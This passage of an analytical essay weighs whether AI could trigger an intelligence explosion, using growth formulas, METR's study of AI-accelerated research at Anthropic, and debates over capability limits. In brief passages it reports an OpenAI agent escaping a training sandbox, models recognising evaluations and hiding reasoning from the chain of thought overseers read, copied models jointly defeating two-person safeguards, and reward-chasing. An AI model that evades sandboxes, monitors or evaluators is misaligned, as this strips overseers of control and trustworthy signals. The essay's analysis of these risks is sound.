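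Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* makes the growth rate proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, which means λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

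Nobody knows the ratio well. Davidson and colleagues report that Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. They also cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows results for two of these values, assuming λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ/β = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | λ/β = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
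| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

The gap widens as the process goes on. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve about ten-trillion-fold, or 43 doublings, before reaching physical limits. That would take about seven years at a ratio of 1.2 and about 400 years at 0.8. Both values are well inside the published ranges, so the evidence doesn't yet show whether to expect an explosion or a long slowdown. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. They would raise this to about 75% if AI also took over chip design, and to about 90% if robots built the chips and factories as well. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

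The model also leaves out the chips that AI researchers need for their experiments, in addition to those they need for thinking. Better software doesn't supply more chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, doubling the number of AI researchers will help much less than the formula implies.

*S* also doesn't measure intelligence. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the full ten-trillion-fold improvement would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That would be an enormous change, but the formula can't show whether it would be as large as the gap between a mouse and a person.

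How closely AI thinking resembles human thinking affects λ. In the formula, better software acts like a larger workforce, so AI researchers that think like people would be enough to start the process. If machines think differently from people, they may find improvements that people overlook, and extra effort would yield more progress. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so a million copies may all pursue the same bad idea, which a million people with different educations would be less likely to do.

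### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

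METR's report was the largest reason for the AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes the project's Eli Lifland, whose middle estimate for when an AI could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland says that if METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of the project's *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. He also complains that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same trend.

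Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even an accurate answer would be compatible with METR's estimate, because if AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only twice as fast.

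Other estimates start from computer code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this figure and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The inference holds only if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which is doubtful for code written by AI, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. An earlier update by the AI Futures Project shows how widely such estimates vary. A METR study found that AI made coders only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, respondents' average estimate was 4 times.

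OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI's researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. That is a large share, but a tool that multiplied research output by 12 would be worth far more. Naam adds that at a stricter standard of 80% success, the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

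Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of intelligence explosions objects that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra also calls for far more concrete evidence. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

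Even a reliable doubling would not show that λ/β exceeds 1. Progress speeds up whenever AI takes over work that people used to do, and it can keep speeding up until no such work is left. The ratio determines what happens after that. People still direct the research at Anthropic, mostly using AI as an assistant, so the company's acceleration so far would be expected whether progress later explodes or slows. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

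### Research taste

Much of the debate about these forecasts treats research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, as the main thing holding AI back. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people are still needed because they have better ideas and better taste, and if that changes, the rest follows. McCandlish, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A lack of taste is one possible explanation, and it might also explain why the tests of AI that models designed were of no use to METR's staff.

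Taste matters more when ideas take more time and computing power to test. A researcher who can run quick, small experiments can try a hundred ideas and keep the best one, and needs little taste. But a full training run takes months and a large share of a company's computers, so someone has to choose the idea in advance. Small experiments can guide that choice, but some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. Poor taste therefore wouldn't stop AI from improving AI, but it would waste much of the extra effort, which would lower λ in the formula.

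The third step is probably weakest here for current systems. There is plenty of evidence that they are getting better at solving problems, but little on whether they are getting better at choosing which ones to work on. The proportionality thesis requires both abilities to improve together, or problem-solving to improve so much that choosing badly hardly matters.

### Whether self-improvement needs continual learning

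Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, raises a different objection. An intelligence explosion requires a system to expand its knowledge and build on the result, and he argues that current methods have trouble doing this. People add new knowledge to what they already know, but when a neural network trains on a new task, each update changes its weights to suit that task, and nothing protects the weights that the old tasks relied on. The network often loses earlier abilities as a result. Researchers can prevent this by mixing old examples into the new training, but Erden argues that this becomes impractical for an agent that meets millions of situations in its life, because it must keep storing and relearning its past. He doesn't count a language model's use of the text in its context window as learning, because the weights stay the same.

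The description of the problem is accurate, but Good's argument only requires one machine to design the next, not any single machine to keep learning. A company can save what its agents discover, add it to the training data and train a successor on old and new material together. Storing the old material is not a serious obstacle for a company that already keeps trillions of tokens. A scientific community works similarly, since its members die and their students learn from what they wrote.

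This reply still leaves training time as a limit on how fast AI can improve. If a new model takes three months to train, there can be only about four full generations a year, however fast the researchers think. Davidson and colleagues note that smaller improvements after the main training take much less time, so not every improvement has to wait for a new model. But a mind that could absorb every discovery immediately would improve faster, so the lack of continual learning is a reason to expect a slower explosion, not to rule one out.

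Erden also argues that no model can learn from data that doesn't exist in its training set. Systems trained by trial and reward, such as AlphaProof, produce new data as they practise, which weakens this objection. The objection remains strong where practice requires the physical world, as in robotics and much of medicine.

His other complaint is that nobody can understand a neural network well enough to modify its parts as an engineer modifies an engine. I. J. Good imagined machines designing better machines, but today's developers design a training procedure and then see what it produces. An AI doing this research would presumably do the same. It could improve the procedure without understanding its own weights, just as a breeder can improve wheat without knowing which genes are responsible.

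### What might prevent it

Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion failed to happen, the most likely reason would be that someone chose to prevent it. Companies or governments might decide not to build the next system. The machines might also be unwilling to build it, because their designers made them so or because they saw that a more capable successor was not in their interest. A machine that shared the human desire to survive would have a reason to hesitate. Current models may lack this reason, since Karpathy's account of their origin suggests that they don't have that desire.

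Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. The debate in 2026 partly fits that prediction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. METR's review of Anthropic ended on 29 October, too soon to show whether Amodei's call had any effect.

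## How a singularity would differ under each answer

Suppose nobody slows AI companies down, and AI takes over most research. If the systems reason as people do, the effect would be like hiring an enormous number of fast workers, which economists know roughly how to estimate. If the systems are a different kind of mind, economists have no earlier case to estimate from.

### An economy of copied workers

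The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the human-like case in the most detail. *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to scan particular people's brains and run them as software, without understanding how brains work. Each emulation, or "em", thinks like the person it came from. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Anyone who can pay for the hardware can add another worker, so competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. The economy now takes roughly two decades to double, but Hanson's em economy doubles about every month, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year.

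Hanson could go into this much detail because ems are people. He assumes that they need rest, care about status and become less flexible as they age, and then applies ordinary economics and psychology. Today's AI systems are not scans of human brains. If they reason as people do, his conclusions about cheap copying should still hold for them, but his conclusions about rest and status probably would not.

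Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a similar workforce, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei expects it to speed up progress in biology and medicine about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup, because experiments on living things take time, data are scarce, and laws and physical limits still apply.

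The growth formula for AI research gives a rough check on such numbers. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, multiplying it by a hundred makes progress about 16 times as fast.

In a debate on the Extropians' mailing list, collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge wrote that speeding up copied human minds gives only weak superhumanity, since "the participants would not become much greater within themselves". He considered this a modest sort of singularity. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that a singularity of this kind had already happened, because firms, markets and contracts let thousands of people build things that no individual could. He had heard, for example, that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. He thought that linking minds together directly would transform individual lives, but that large organisations would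 go on working much as they do now.

### What more thinking cannot speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Reading, thinking and writing take 80 of them, and AI can do this part 100 times as fast. The other 20 days are spent on experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is only about 4.8 times as fast.

| Change to the project | Days needed | Speed-up |
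|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking is 100 times as fast | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Thinking takes no time at all | 20 | 5 |
| Thinking is 100 times as fast and half the experiments are unnecessary | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further hardly helps, but choosing better experiments helps a great deal. If thinking became 100 times as fast, research could reach Amodei's tenfold pace only if experiments took up no more than about 9% of the original time. Extra workers speed up experiments only when the experiments can run in parallel. A million copies could test a million compounds at once if someone supplied the laboratories, but they could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

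The two answers begin to diverge in the last row of the table. A workforce of excellent human-like scientists would waste fewer experiments than an average one. A different kind of mind might avoid far more experiments, for example by predicting most results accurately enough to skip the test. So the forecasts should differ most in fields where better thinking can replace slow experiments, and be similar where those experiments are unavoidable.

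Faster thinking also moves the bottleneck to testing. If AI helps a laboratory think of ten times as many hypotheses, but the laboratory can't test any more than before, most of the new ones will have to wait. Research taste then becomes more valuable, because someone has to choose which hypotheses to test first.

### Beyond the event horizon

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. By 1998 he argued only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that it would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. He offered only admitted speculation about what the world would look like after that.

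Hanson found this exasperating. He had asked why faster processors should mean faster progress. Growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and computers had become far faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. When Vinge restated his position, Hanson concluded that "singularity" seemed to mean little more than big changes once superhumans arrive. The complaint is fair, but a more specific theory would have had to treat the new minds as a larger quantity of the old ones, which Vinge denied. Vinge's own forecasts show how little the idea rules out. He thought the most likely outcome was a very abrupt takeoff through networks of many small devices, and the next most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complex enough software.

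Human milestones are also less useful if AI is different in kind. In the workforce scenario, a system that can do a junior researcher's job will probably be able to do a senior researcher's job before long, and people know what that job involves. A different kind of mind might have important abilities with no human counterpart, and people don't write tests for abilities they haven't thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes giving the company's models open mathematical problems for more than a year, then getting a series of groundbreaking results after an upgrade to a model that was better at predicting text. Pachocki expects more abilities of that importance soon, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

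Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' list, argued that even a very large gap between minds leaves some room for prediction. People often compared humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. Finney pointed out that a butterfly's instincts contain a crude model of the world in which a person is a large animal to avoid, and that this model is right when the person is carrying a net. Lice and cockroaches thrive among people without understanding anything about them. We might likewise get a few simple things right about minds far beyond ours.

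Finney's examples, though, are species that survived contact with humans. The dodo evolved on an island without large predators and showed little fear of the sailors who landed there. Its instincts had worked for a very long time but did not protect it from people. Insects also had many generations to adapt to humans, which people might not have with AI.

### Predicting a stronger player

In chess, people can predict that a much better mind will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could foresee the moves would play as well as it does. This was true of Deep Blue and is true of today's strongest programs, which have ratings of around 3,600. The human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, is 2,882. If the two rating scales matched, a program would score about 98% against Carlsen at his best, but people and programs play in separate pools, so the scales may not match exactly.

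Endgames are a more extreme case. Programmers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In one of these positions, a player can force checkmate in 549 moves. Grandmasters can't see the purpose of most of those moves, but the outcome is certain. A difference in kind therefore doesn't make a mind wholly unpredictable. Past Vinge's horizon, people would have more trouble predicting its moves than the result.

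This works because everyone knows what a chess program is trying to do. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A spectator who thought the game was ordinary chess would expect the stronger program to finish with more pieces, and the stronger the program was, the more often the spectator would be wrong. People need to know a very capable AI's goals to predict what it will achieve, and the more capable it is, the worse a mistake about those goals becomes.

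Chess also has rules that both players know, whereas outside chess a stronger player may find moves its opponent didn't know existed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed-off software environment, in September 2026. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

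### Judging values from behaviour

People usually infer each other's values from what they say and do. This works fairly well because people have so much in common, including fear of disgrace and some reluctance to hurt people they know. If AI systems are human-like, the same inference should work about as well for them. If they are not, a model might write exactly as an honest person does while something other than honesty determines how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

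Anthropic's own tests leave both possibilities open. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the company's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that models also increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Good conduct would still be reassuring in a person who knew they were being tested, because most job applicants who behave well in interviews turn out to be decent colleagues, but nobody has comparable experience of these models. Kaplan adds that a better pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it into the chain of thought that overseers read.

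AI wouldn't necessarily be safe if it reasoned like people, either. Banks often require two people to approve a large payment, because both are much less likely to be dishonest or careless than one alone. If two copies of one model do the approving and see the same information, they will probably make the same decision. So a workforce of copies could defeat safeguards designed for people even if every copy thought exactly like a person.

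### The pace of adoption

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think neither picture describes what will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly through medicine, law and other high-stakes work.

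They also doubt that greater intelligence would help much with some important tasks. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, even a strongly superhuman AI would have less of an advantage in such fields than the word "superhuman" suggests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", later explained that its effects could be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, and that "normal" doesn't mean dull or harmless. In November 2025 they published a list of shared views with members of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are very different. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree partly about when such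 systems will arrive and partly about what institutions would do with them.

The Extropians had the same argument in 1998. Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could take them in, which would cause a "social shear" between people pushing ahead and people holding back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the speed at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

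Hanson's point is strong for hospitals and courts but weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new research agent the day they finish it without anyone else having to reorganise. Anthropic's models have probably been improving at twice their earlier pace while much of the economy has hardly changed. AI could remain a normal technology for most people for years while the systems changed very fast, and an agent can break out of a sandbox whether or not anyone has adopted it.

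### How far beyond people

The question now matters in practice because AI companies have begun to discuss limits. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would apply even to well-behaved systems because Altman and Brockman think a perfectly aligned AI could still end up beyond human control. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

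Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems at 0.76. At those losses, the models typically give the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects the next important abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. These losses are for OpenAI's internal code, so they directly measure only how well the models predict that code.

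Nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the minimum is 0.60, cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same cut removes about a sixth. Pachocki accepts that near the minimum, small gains in prediction will correspond to large gains in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

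Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming OpenAI's openness and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointing out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. The Chinese report gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
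|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Pachocki had listed this weakness too, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz observes that on OpenAI's graph GPT-5.2 is hardly better than GPT-4, though almost three years separate them. Kaplan also expects a limit on loss alone to make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

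Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model's loss of 0.819 with the similar loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model only because OpenAI had given Microsoft access to the test text and both companies split text into tokens the same way.

A limit "relative to people" also requires a human score, and perplexity doesn't provide a useful one. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token of ordinary text than the smallest GPT-3 model, so by this measure AI passed human level when it could barely hold a conversation.

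Models' exam scores can be compared with human scores, but they stop being informative near the top. GPT-3 got 43.9% on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, and GPT-4 got 86.4%. Understanding AI explains that a legitimate score can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A test like this can show that a model has caught up with the people who wrote it, but not how far it has surpassed them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this ceiling by combining many tests into one scale. The index works well for comparing models with each other, but a single number doesn't show whether a model improved at mathematics or at everyday work.

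All these proposals assume that "more intelligent than people" is a position on one scale. Pachocki had argued in *An Alien Mind* that no single scale can rank these systems against people. He can still consistently use perplexity as a warning sign, because a warning sign can be useful without measuring the size of the danger. Altman and Brockman do need a measurement, because they want to limit the distance between AI and people.

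If AI is human-like reasoning at scale, a limit on each model's intelligence misses much of the danger. A company could stay under the limit and still run ten million copies at a hundred times human speed, so the limit would have to cover computing power or the number of copies. If AI is different in kind, the abilities of a single model matter more, but a single measure of intelligence may hide a dangerous ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recommends giving at least as much attention to how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

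Kaplan proposes that companies test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up AI research, let outside auditors work on their premises, and wait for a time before using a new model to build its successor. A company could do all of this without knowing how much more intelligent the model is than a person.
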